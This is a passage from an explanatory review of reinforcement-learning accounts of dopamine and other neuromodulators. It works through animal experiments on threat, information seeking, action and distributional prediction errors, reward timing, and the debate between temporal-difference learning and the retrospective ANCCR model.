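Akiti and colleagues explain this with a shaping bonus for threat, which makes the mouse initially predict that a new object is dangerous. Suppose the predicted threat is 1 at the object and 0 at a spot nearby, the learning rate is 0.5, and the object is harmless. On the first visit, moving from the spot to the object produces a threat error of 1, which raises the predicted threat at the spot to 0.5. The predicted threat at the object falls to 0.5 because nothing bad happens there. After the next three visits, the predicted threat at the spot is 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25, so the mouse becomes more wary before it relaxes.

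If the mouse stays away whenever the threat at the spot exceeds 0.4, it will not return after the first visit, so it will never discover that the object is harmless. With a starting threat of 0.6, the threat at the spot would peak at 0.3, and the mouse would keep exploring. Small differences in the first dopamine response could thus produce lasting differences in behaviour. Akiti and colleagues also reproduced the behaviour with a model in which dopamine in the tail signals salience and too much salience causes avoidance, so the behaviour alone does not prove that the signal is a threat prediction.

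A rewarding novelty signal might still exist elsewhere, but the evidence from the ventral striatum is mixed. Kutlu and colleagues saw dopamine rise there in response to a new light, while *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports no response to new odours until mice had received a reward after smelling them.

### Information that cannot change the reward

An animal might explore to find out what will happen, even when what it learns about is not new. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) tested this by letting monkeys choose between two coloured targets. After a short delay, either target led to a large or a small amount of water with equal probability. One target first produced a cue that showed which amount was coming, while the other produced a cue that did not. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, even though they could not use the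 information to get more water.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning does not predict the preference for the informative target. If the large amount of water is worth 1 and the small amount 0, both targets are worth 0.5. Yet the dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded more to the informative target, and this difference was related to how strongly the monkey preferred that target. The simplest change to the theory is to count information as a reward. If information is worth 0.1, the informative target is worth 0.6.

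This change implies that there should also be prediction errors about information. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2011) found such signals in the lateral habenula, a small region that inhibits dopamine neurons. Some of its neurons responded when the monkey unexpectedly received, or failed to receive, information about the reward.

It is less clear that information is a primary reward. Information usually helps an animal get food or avoid harm, so adult monkeys may have learned to value it long before the experiment. Advance notice might also help them prepare to drink.

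Another possibility is that the monkeys valued the anticipation rather than the information. Knowing that a large reward is coming might make the wait pleasant enough to outweigh the disappointment of expecting a small one. If so, animals should be less keen on information about bad outcomes. Ahmad Jezzini and colleagues (2021) found that monkeys' attitudes to advance information about punishments are distinct from their attitudes to information about rewards, which is hard to explain if all information is rewarding in the same way. Information about a coming reward can evidently act as a reward for monkeys, but to show that it is a primary reward, experimenters would need animals that had never been able to benefit from such information.

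## Prediction errors about actions, odds and delays

In the original theory, every dopamine neuron carries the same reward prediction error, so the whole striatum learns from a single number. The theory doesn't account for dopamine neurons that respond to movement, threats or particular sights. These neurons could still signal prediction errors if the brain computes many errors at once, for example about which action the animal takes, how large a reward might be, or when it will arrive. Any such signal should change when the animal's prediction changes, even if the event stays the same.

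### Dopamine at the start of a movement

Mark Howe and Daniel Dombeck (2016) imaged dopamine axons in the dorsal striatum of mice running on a treadmill. Many axons became active in bursts as the mice sped up, and a mostly separate set responded to unexpected water. Joaquim Alves da Silva and colleagues (2018) found that many dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra became more active just before a mouse began to move. Silencing these neurons in a motionless mouse made it less likely to start moving, but silencing them during a movement had little effect on it.

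Dopamine might therefore help to start movements, although stimulating dopamine neurons at natural strength usually doesn't start them. Or dopamine released at the start of a movement may teach the striatum to repeat it.

### An error about the animal's own actions

An action prediction error is the action an animal takes minus how strongly it predicted that action in its present state. The action counts as 1 if the animal takes it and 0 if it doesn't:

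new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (action − old habit strength)

Suppose the habit of turning right after a low tone starts with a strength of 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. If a mouse turns right on three trials in a row, the errors are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and the strength rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. The rule does not include reward. Over many trials, the strength settles near the proportion of trials on which the mouse turns right.

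A mouse that chooses at random therefore ends up with a habit strength of about 0.5 for each side, which favours neither. But if ordinary reward learning leads it to turn right after 90 percent of low tones, the strength of that habit approaches 0.9. The habit then favours turning right even if the water loses its value, and each further right turn maintains it.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues looked for this error in the tail of the striatum, where dopamine also responds to threats. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went to a port on the left or right. The tones indicated which port would give water.

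Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose as the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and hardly responded to the water. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to the water and dipped when none came. Leaving out the tones did not change the response in the tail of the striatum, so it was not a response to sound.

If dopamine in the tail simply reported movement, identical turns should always produce the same response. If it carries an action prediction error, the response should be smaller when the sound makes the turn more predictable. Several results support the second possibility:

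- The response shrank over training, and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for this.
- It was smaller when the mouse had made the same turn after the same sound on the previous trial.
- It grew when white noise replaced the familiar sound, although the mouse made a familiar movement. White noise produced no response when the mouse was exploring an open arena, so novelty alone does not explain the increase.
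- It did not change when the water reward was larger or smaller than expected.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Task events explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the tail's dopamine signal, compared with 31 percent in the ventral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues also excluded eight mice whose signals responded to reward, because they thought the fibres had probably missed the tail. They checked the fibre position in six of these mice. The exclusion was reasonable, since dopamine just in front of the tail does respond to reward, but it makes the lack of reward responses in the remaining mice less informative.

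To test whether the signal drives learning, the team stimulated dopamine release on one side of the tail as mice chose the opposite port. Over the session, the mice developed a bias towards that port. The stimulation did not change the choice on the same trial, and it did not make mice start moving or move differently in an open arena. It also had no effect when delivered at the outcome or when mice chose freely without a sound to guide them. Dopamine in the tail therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and an action without making the action more rewarding. Natural variation in the dopamine response fits this too, since mice were more likely to repeat a choice, and followed a more similar path, after a larger response.

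Mice without dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum learned the task more slowly and never performed as well as other mice, although they moved between the ports just as fast. Silencing D1 or D2 neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but affected choices once mice were right on more than about 65 percent of trials. This is expected if reward learning first establishes a consistent choice and repetition then strengthens it. In a computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, while one with both kinds of error mastered it faster than one with only reward prediction errors.

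The connection with habit comes mainly from such models. Researchers could test it directly by making the water worthless to the mice and checking whether those without dopamine in the tail of the striatum give up their learned choices sooner than other mice.

It is also unclear how the tail can carry errors about both actions and threats. Greenstreet and colleagues recorded threat responses in the same mice, but their stimulation did not cause avoidance, unlike stimulation in the tail in the earlier experiment. Different dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. The subtype marked by *Anxa1*, which is active when mice speed up, is a candidate for the action signal.

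### Learning the odds of different rewards

The value in standard temporal-difference learning is an average, so a guaranteed reward of 5 has the same value as an even chance of 0 or 10. An animal close to starvation might still have good reason to prefer one of them. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps information about the range of possible rewards by learning many predictions at once.

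It does this by giving positive and negative errors different weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies positive errors by α₊ and negative errors by α₋ before they change its prediction, V. If rewards of 0 and 10 are equally likely, V stops changing on average when the upward and downward changes balance:

α₊ × (10 − V) = α₋ × (V − 0)

V = 10 × α₊/(α₊ + α₋)

With weights that add up to 1, three neurons would learn the following predictions.

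| Weight on positive errors | Weight on negative errors | Prediction for 0 or 10 at even odds | Prediction for a certain 5 | Error if 5 arrives when 0 or 10 was expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 5 | −3 |

A neuron that gives more weight to worse-than-expected rewards settles at a pessimistic prediction, and one that gives more weight to better-than-expected rewards settles at an optimistic one. The spread of the predictions indicates how variable the reward is. A reward of 5 can also produce a burst in one neuron and a pause in another, which can't happen if all the neurons share one prediction.

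Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for these differences in existing recordings from the VTA of mice. In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Of 40 light-identified dopamine neurons in six mice, 13 fired above their resting rate when 5 microlitres arrived and 10 fired below it. Dabney and colleagues estimated each neuron's reversal point, the amount of water that left its firing unchanged. Neurons with higher reversal points tended to respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the theory predicts.

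In a second task, odours signalled water with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent. Of 31 dopamine neurons in five mice, 10 responded to the 50 percent odour more like the 90 percent odour (optimistic), and 9 responded to it more like the 10 percent odour (pessimistic). By chance, only about three neurons should have differed significantly in either direction. Neighbouring GABA neurons, which help subtract the expected reward, showed the same mix of optimistic and pessimistic responses.

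Some simpler explanations of these differences are unlikely:

- **Noisy measurements.** Reversal points estimated from half the trials predicted those from the other half.
- **Changes in mood or thirst between sessions.** Neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed, and a neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked in anticipation.
- **Different resting rates or response curves around one shared prediction.** These can make reversal points appear to differ, but Dabney and colleagues found that they do not reproduce the link between reversal point and steepness.

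Even so, the recordings do not establish that the brain uses the neurons' differences to learn the odds. Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the reward-size recordings. One reason for the disagreement may be that Dabney and colleagues ignored the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when neurons fired more for every amount. Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma (2024) showed that neurons with a limited range of firing rates would also need varied reversal points just to report the size of a reward accurately. On that view, the differences help describe the present reward and need not store a distribution of future rewards.

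### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the striatum

If the brain learns the odds of different rewards, neurons that receive dopamine should represent those odds. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained mice with six odours. Two predicted no water, two predicted 4 microlitres, and two predicted an even chance of 2 or 6 microlitres. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and variable rewards, so any difference in neural activity between the two should not be due to preference or movement.

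In recordings from about 14,000 neurons across the striatum, the two odours for the variable reward produced patterns of activity more like each other than like the patterns for the fixed reward. This difference was clearest in the lateral part of the accumbens shell. It depended on the pattern across neurons. Lowet and colleagues found no more single neurons that followed variability than the neurons' responses to particular odours would produce by chance.

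In five of these mice, the team had used a toxin before training to destroy dopamine axons in the lateral ventral striatum on one side of the brain. Neurons there still distinguished odours that predicted water from those that did not, but they separated fixed and variable rewards less well. This supports a role for dopamine in learning the odds. It is less clear why the neurons still encoded the average reward. Some dopamine axons may have remained, the healthy side may have supplied the information, or the striatum may not need dopamine to learn the average.

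Lowet and colleagues propose that D1 neurons lean towards optimistic predictions and D2 neurons towards pessimistic ones, because D1 neurons learn mainly from bursts of dopamine and D2 neurons mainly from dips. With the weights in the table, the optimistic prediction would be 5.2 for the variable reward and the pessimistic one 2.8, while both would be 4 for the fixed reward. D1 activity should therefore differ more between the variable reward and no reward than between the fixed reward and no reward, while D2 activity should differ less.

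Imaging D1 and D2 neurons separately, in four mice for each type, showed this pattern. Exciting or inhibiting either type also changed the mice's licking much as the model predicted. However, a closely related model that learns a different summary of the odds fitted about equally well.

A monkey experiment found further support outside the striatum. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in decisions, also range from optimistic to pessimistic. They differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors, which is more central to the theory than a difference in firing after learning.

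Distributional learning may help animals with more than handling risk. Game-playing programs learn considerably better with distributional methods, and Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, suggest that this is because the varied errors help a network form more useful internal representations. In line with this, the odours themselves were harder to tell apart from striatal activity on the damaged side in Lowet and colleagues' mice.

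### Learning when a reward will come

A single value can't separate the size of a reward from its delay, because a small reward soon may be worth as much as a larger one later. Neurons with different discount factors can separate them. Suppose one neuron has a discount factor of 0.5 per second and another has 0.8. Each neuron's response to a cue would be the size of the reward multiplied by that neuron's discount factor once for each second of delay.

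| What the cue predicts | Neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 | Neuron with a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit after 1 second | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 units after 2 seconds | 0.5 | 1.28 |

The first neuron responds equally to both cues, but the ratio between the two neurons' responses gives the delay. Each second of delay multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so a ratio of 1.6 means one second and 2.56 means two. Once the delay is known, either response gives the size of the reward. If several rewards may come at different times, separating them requires more neurons with more discount factors.

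Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that dopamine neurons in mice have different discount factors. A neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to discount steeply in another, so the discount factor seems to be partly a property of the cell. This may help explain why earlier estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 per second, since each experiment could have sampled different neurons.

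Different discount factors could also explain why dopamine ramps vary between neurons. In the corridor described earlier, the last three values before the reward are 0.64, 0.80 and 1. A neuron that uses these values but has a discount factor of 0.9 per step has errors of 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.08 and then 0.9 × 1 − 0.80 = 0.10, so its activity ramps up. With a discount factor of 0.7, the errors are −0.08 and then −0.10, so its activity ramps down.

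Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) studied reward delays and sizes together in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. They used light to identify dopamine neurons in six mice, and estimated how steeply each neuron discounted delayed rewards and how it responded to different amounts of water. They could reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely to arrive, and when, from less than half a second of the neurons' combined response to a cue. The predicted times also matched when the mice began to lick.

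Such a map would let an animal change its priorities without relearning everything. For example, if it had only a few seconds to feed, it could ignore the part of the map that represents later rewards.

According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the team works, the neurons adjusted when rewards usually came late. The discount factor could still be partly a property of each cell if the neurons shift together, so that those that discount most steeply still do so after the shift.

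*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine in rats reflects the longest time horizons in the ventral striatum, shorter ones in the dorsomedial striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. This would make sense if the ventral striatum learns about distant goals and the dorsolateral striatum learns about the details of movement. But *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* argues that differences in how quickly stored values fade could produce some of the same patterns.

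A mixture of discount factors might also explain why animals and people commonly show hyperbolic discounting, in which each extra second of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion than the last. With one discount factor, the proportion stays the same. Averaging the values from factors of 0.5 and 0.9 makes the first second reduce the value by 30 percent, but the eleventh by only about 10 percent. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that averaging over many discount factors produces hyperbolic discounting. The recordings show the necessary variety of discount factors, but not that the brain averages over them when making a choice.

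### Errors based on part of the available information

Engelhard and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons responded to a particular sight or movement in their virtual maze, which learning about odds and delays doesn't explain. Many of these neurons also responded to the reward at the end.

The theory mentioned earlier, in which each dopamine neuron has only some of the brain's information, is the feature-specific model of Rachel Lee, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2024). The value of a situation is the sum of contributions from its many features, and each neuron uses only its own part of that sum:

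neuron's error = its share of r + γ × its part of V(next) − its part of V(now)

Suppose a light contributes 0.8 to the expected reward and a tone contributes 0.2. A reward of 1 arrives, and two neurons each receive half of it. The error is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for the neuron that receives information about the light, and 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 for the one that receives information about the tone. The errors sum to 0, as they should for a fully predicted reward, but anyone recording only one of these neurons would see a nonzero error, which would look like a mistake.

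If a target in the striatum receives dopamine from enough of these neurons, it can learn from the ordinary reward prediction error. The Transmitter reports Joshua Dudman's objection that the model matches the data only qualitatively. A stronger test would use the information each neuron receives to predict how much it should respond.

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), Liebana, Laffere and colleagues found evidence that partial errors can also drive learning separately. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel towards the centre when a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and 30 learned the task. Some of the 30 used the patterns on both sides. Others learned to respond to the pattern on one side and made the opposite choice whenever they did not see it there. A mouse's early preference for left or right choices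 predicted which strategy it would use weeks later.

In mice that relied on one pattern, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum came to respond to that pattern and not to the other, even when the mice chose equally well on both sides. Dopamine also responded weakly to water after the pattern the mice used and strongly after the other one, as if a visible pattern could predict reward only when it guided their choices. A full reward prediction error would be the same after both patterns if they led to water equally often. For a mouse that earned water on 80 percent of trials with either pattern, it would be 0.2 whenever the water arrived.

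Liebana and colleagues then stimulated dopamine axons in the dorsolateral striatum of five trained mice after incorrect choices. This made the mice choose less accurately when they saw the pattern they relied on, but had little effect on other trials. Giving water after incorrect choices changed behaviour on all trial types, especially those without that pattern. The best-fitting model therefore needed a separate prediction error for each pathway.

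This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the feature-specific model, in which every target learns from the sum of the errors. Both could be right if dopamine signals mix more widely in some parts of the striatum than in others. Liebana and colleagues recorded from the dorsal striatum, while the feature-specific model was based on recordings in the VTA, whose neurons project mostly to the ventral striatum.

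## Learning backwards from reward to cause

In the accounts described so far, an animal uses prediction errors to correct its forecast of what comes next. It could instead wait until something important happens, look back for what came before, and base its predictions on that. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Vijay Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant, searches their memory for a cause, and avoids the restaurant in future. Namboodiri's laboratory has developed this idea into the main rival to temporal-difference (TD) learning as an account of dopamine.

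### Two questions about a cue

The prospective question about a cue is how often reward follows it. The retrospective question is how often the cue preceded the reward. Suppose that in one hour an animal hears 20 tones and receives 10 rewards, each just after a tone. The tone preceded every reward, but reward followed only half of the tones. Bayes' rule converts one answer into the other:

P(reward, given the cue) = P(cue, given a reward) × rate of rewards / rate of cues

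Here that is 1 × 10/20, or 0.5.

Neither answer shows whether the cue is informative, because rewards might be just as common without it. Robert Rescorla found that animals don't learn to fear a cue if shocks are equally frequent with and without it, even though the cue and the shock often occur together. Rescorla concluded that conditioning depends on contingency, which is how much more likely an outcome is with a cue than without it. The usual measure is:

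ΔP = P(outcome with the cue) − P(outcome without the cue)

Contingency can also be measured retrospectively, as how much more likely the cue is to have just occurred when a reward arrives than at other times.

### How the retrospective model works

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In the model, each time a cue occurs, its memory trace jumps and then fades. The more often the cue occurs, the higher the trace's average level. When a reward arrives, the model compares the trace at that moment with its average.

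Suppose the trace jumps by 1 at each cue and fades to 37 percent of its size in 10 seconds. If the cue occurs once a minute, the trace averages 0.17. If the cue comes three seconds before each reward, the trace is at least 0.74 when the reward arrives. This is well above average, so the cue precedes reward more often than chance would predict. If the cue were unrelated to reward, the trace would also average 0.17 at the time of reward, so the difference from its overall average would be 0. The trace fades faster when events are frequent, which is why Floeder and colleagues expected dopamine ramps only with short gaps between trials.

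The model next uses Bayes' rule to turn the retrospective association into a prediction. It combines the prospective and retrospective contingencies in a weighted sum and adjusts the result for other cues that could explain the reward. Once the contingency passes a threshold, the animal treats the cue as a cause of reward.

In this model, dopamine signals whether the present event is a "meaningful causal target", an event whose causes are worth learning. Sugar has this status from the start, and a tone gains it when the animal learns that the tone leads to sugar. In simple tasks, the signal looks much like a reward prediction error, so Jeong and colleagues needed tasks in which the two theories predict different dopamine signals.

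### Tests of the model in mice

The researchers ran eleven tests while measuring dopamine release in the accumbens core. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A reward prediction error should be largest for the first drops and then shrink slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience in all eight mice. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the response didn't grow because the brain was still learning how good the sugar was.

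When a tone predicted sugar three seconds later, the dopamine response to the tone appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation. This is weaker evidence against TD learning, because licking might begin only once value passes some threshold. It is harder for TD learning to explain what happened when Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, TD learning predicts that the tone's value should have fallen from 0.73 to 0.39.

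In another test, sugar always followed a brief cue by three seconds, but the cues came at random times, so a second cue sometimes arrived before the first cue's sugar. In a standard TD model, the second cue starts a new trial, so the first cue's reward counts as missing and produces a negative error. But dopamine rose at the second cue, though less than at the first.

Jeong and colleagues also trained mice with one cue, then a second cue, then sugar, and silenced dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar. This prevented learning in their TD simulations, but every mouse learned, and dopamine began to rise at the first cue. This is compatible with Maes and colleagues' finding that silencing dopamine neurons impaired second-order conditioning. No food followed the new cue in that experiment, so the rats could learn about it only through the trained cue, whereas Jeong and colleagues'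 mice could link the first cue directly to the sugar.

These results are strong evidence against the TD models that Jeong and colleagues simulated. But a TD model's predictions depend on which states it assigns to the animal, and Jeong and colleagues accept that they could not rule out every choice of states.

### Fewer trials, the same learning

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic assumption of the usual models, that the learning rate is fixed. If it is, 50 pairings of cue and reward should produce much more learning than six.

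Researchers trained thirsty mice for about an hour a day, playing a quarter-second tone before giving them sugar solution and varying the gap between trials across groups. Mice with 60 seconds between trials had 50 trials a day and took 94 trials on average to start licking in anticipation. Those with 600 seconds between trials had six a day and took 8.8 trials on average. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

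| Gap between trials (seconds) | Trials before anticipatory licking | Trials × gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 176 | 88 |
| 60 | 94 | 94 |
| 300 | 16.7 | 84 |
| 600 | 8.8 | 88 |
| 3,600 | 3.6 | 216 |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training to learn, regardless of how many trials it contained. Removing nine out of ten trials didn't change the total training time, so the mice must have learned about ten times as much from each remaining trial. With an hour between trials, however, they took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the 1.3 this pattern predicts.

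Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Fewer trials a day.** Mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50.
- **More time in the apparatus without reward.** Keeping these mice there for another 55 minutes after their six trials did not significantly speed up learning.
- **Fewer sounds.** Adding unrewarded tones of a different pitch to the 600-second gaps did not slow learning.

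How quickly mice learned depended on the time between rewards, not between cues. With 60 seconds between trials, mice learned after 45 rewards when only half of the tones led to sugar, about half as many rewards as they needed when every tone did. Extra deliveries of chocolate milk slowed learning about sugar only slightly, so what matters seems to be mainly the time between rewards of the same kind.

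ANCCR predicts this relationship because its conversion by Bayes' rule is valid only if the retrospective association and the rates of cues and rewards cover the same stretch of the past. The model updates the rates continuously, but it updates the retrospective association only when a reward arrives. If rewards are ten times rarer, each update to the association must count ten times as much to cover the same period.

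Burke and colleagues also tested a TD model whose learning rate grows with the interval between rewards. It fitted the behaviour almost as well as ANCCR did, but it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. The spacing results are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate per trial than against prediction errors. ANCCR explains why the learning rate scales with the interval, while TD theorists would have to add the scaling as an assumption.

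### Extra rewards with and without a warning

The best evidence for the TD side comes from contingency degradation, in which experimenters weaken the link between cue and reward by adding rewards that the cue does not predict. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) first taught mice that water followed odour A 75 percent of the time. Odour B never led to water, and some trials had neither odour nor water.

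One group then began receiving water on 75 percent of the blank trials, without warning. Another group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, preceded it. In both groups, the chance of water after odour A stayed at 0.75, while the chance on trials without odour A rose from 0 to 0.5, so ΔP fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The retrospective association also fell by the same amount in both groups, because odour A now preceded only half of the rewards.

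Uncued extra water reduced both the mice's anticipatory licking after odour A and their dopamine response to that odour. When the extra water was cued, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell much less.

A TD model can explain the difference if the time between trials also has value. The error at odour A is roughly the value just after it minus the value just before it. Suppose the value after the odour is 0.7. If water rarely comes without odour A, the value beforehand might be 0.1, so the error is 0.6. If water may arrive at any moment without warning, the value beforehand might rise to 0.4, which reduces the error to 0.3. When odour C precedes all the extra water, the mouse knows that no water will come until it smells something, so the value beforehand rises less.

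This makes the TD error a measure of contingency. ΔP compares the average chance of reward with and without the cue, while the TD error compares the cue with what the animal expected at that moment. Qian and colleagues' best model also assumed that the mouse grows more confident over time that the next trial is about to start. They tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the difference between the groups.

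However, TD does not fully explain the licking. Hennig and colleagues point out that the value after odour A was the same throughout, so licking should not have fallen if it depended on value alone. This is one reason they conclude, as described earlier, that dopamine errors also affect licking directly.

### What the two sides dispute

In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Naoshige Uchida argues that TD learning, like ANCCR, looks backward, because a TD error changes the value of earlier states. Computer scientists call this the backward view of TD learning, and it is mathematically equivalent to the forward view, in which each state predicts future reward. Uchida thinks it matters more that the two models differ in what the animal learns and when. A TD learner estimates value and corrects it at every moment, while ANCCR learns the probabilities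 that link cues and rewards, mainly when a meaningful event occurs.

Uchida also argues that ANCCR fails to explain two well-known dopamine responses. The first is the brief rise or fall when mice are suddenly moved forward or backward along a virtual track. Jeong and colleagues had reported that ANCCR reproduced this, but Uchida's group found that the output of Jeong's code did not match the recordings. The second is the dip when a reward fails to arrive, which is deeper if the cue had signalled a higher chance of reward. This follows directly from a prediction error, but Uchida says ANCCR needs untested assumptions to produce it.

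Burke and colleagues found another problem for standard TD models, which predict that the dip emerges no later in learning than the response to the cue. In mice that received sugar after half of the tones, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after an average of 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip emerged only after 107. ANCCR predicts this delay because an omission means nothing to the animal until it has learned that the cue causes reward. A TD model could explain the delay if the animal first learns that a reward is coming and only later learns exactly when.

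Namboodiri objects to this flexibility. Theorists can choose new states for each experiment, and if they credit the TD family with every version that works but don't count the failed versions against it, no experiment can refute it.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) has since adjusted the retrospective account too, arguing that animals treat cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, a mouse that had grouped odours A and C together would still find that one of them preceded every cued reward, which would protect its response to odour A. Uncued water, by contrast, would weaken the association with both odours. Generalisation of this kind is well documented, and the mice's fast learning about odour C is consistent with it. But ANCCR did not include it beforehand, so the model can be adjusted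 to fit the result but did not predict it.

### An experiment that could separate the families

A decisive test should depend on a feature that all prospective models share. In these models, an animal changes its prediction about a cue when it encounters the cue and sees what follows. In ANCCR, the animal can weaken the association later, whenever a reward arrives without the cue.

The 2026 experiments used this difference. Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar half the time. In one group, the experimenters then presented tone A alone, without sugar, until the mice stopped licking to it. These mice later relearned both tones quickly, so the original memory had survived. A second group heard unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded B trials. These mice later took as long to relearn tone A as they had taken to learn it originally, and 40 percent of them never relearned it. Silencing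 dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived after tone B prevented this slowing.

Some prospective models can explain the second group's slow relearning. In these models, animals store separate predictions for different situations. The rewarded B trials might have led the mice to conclude that the original situation still applied, so they would have revised their old prediction for tone A.

Separating the two kinds of trial in a third group removed this possibility. These mice had five days of tone A without sugar, as in the first group, then days with only tone B, followed by sugar. A prospective learner should keep its memory of tone A, because tone A never occurs on the later days. Generalisation between the tones would not explain a loss either, because rewards after tone B should make tone A seem more valuable. But the mice relearned tone A more slowly than tone B.

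This is the strongest evidence so far for learning backwards from reward, but tone B had also led to sugar more often and more recently, which could explain part of the difference. A fourth group received sugar without any tone on the later days, and relearned both tones slowly. Excluding forgetting would require a group that waits just as long without any reward. The comparison also needs a group that receives the later rewards while light silences their dopamine neurons. If only the mice with both the rewards and normal dopamine lost the memory, a TD model would need more than different states to explain the loss. It would also need a way to learn about tone A in its absence, for example by replaying memories of it.

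## Serotonin, acetylcholine, noradrenaline and the insect brain

A reinforcement learner needs settings, such as how fast to learn and how steeply to discount delayed rewards. In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that the brain adjusts these settings with chemicals other than dopamine. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning* gives the anatomical reason that neurons in a few small areas make each chemical and send axons to much of the brain, so each chemical could carry a single value to many places at once.

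| Chemical | Quantity in the learning algorithm | Effect of a larger quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error | Stored value rises more |
| Serotonin | Discount factor | Later rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature | Choices follow value more closely |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | Each error changes stored value more |

The inverse temperature, β, sets how random choices are. With two options:

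chance of choosing the better option = 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

If the options differ in value by 0.5, the animal picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β is 2 and more than 99 percent of the time when β is 10. Doya's proposal is a useful hypothesis because each row of the table predicts what should change when an experimenter alters only one chemical.

### Serotonin

Most of the serotonin in the forebrain comes from the raphe nuclei of the brainstem. An idea older than Doya's is that serotonin opposes dopamine. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a version that Nathaniel Daw, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan published in 2002, in which a brief rise in serotonin signals a punishment prediction error. Theorists disagree about the slower, tonic signal. Daw and colleagues proposed that it tracks the average rate of reward, according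 to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, while Roshan Cools and colleagues later proposed that it tracks the average rate of punishment, which would slow an animal down when its actions tend to turn out badly.

*Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* found that, across 23 serotonin neurons, firing during a cue was highest when the cue predicted reward, lower when it predicted nothing, and lowest when it predicted punishment. If these neurons encoded punishment, the punishment cue should have excited them most.

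In Doya's table, serotonin sets the discount factor, so more of it should make an animal more patient. In 2014 Kayoko Miyazaki, Doya and colleagues had mice keep their noses in a port while they waited for food. Activating serotonin neurons with light made the mice wait longer before giving up. But in a later experiment, the effect appeared when food came on 75 percent of trials and not when it came on 50 or 25 percent. A higher discount factor should make delayed food more valuable at any of these odds, so serotonin seems to have a more specific effect, perhaps making the mouse more confident that food is coming.

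Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025), in *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, revived the idea that dopamine and serotonin act as opponents, using mice whose dopamine and serotonin neurons they could control separately. Rewards raised dopamine and lowered serotonin in the nucleus accumbens. When the team used light to blunt either response during conditioning, the mice did modestly worse, and blunting both severely disrupted learning. Producing both responses artificially was enough to teach new associations, and it reinforced behaviour more strongly than producing either alone.

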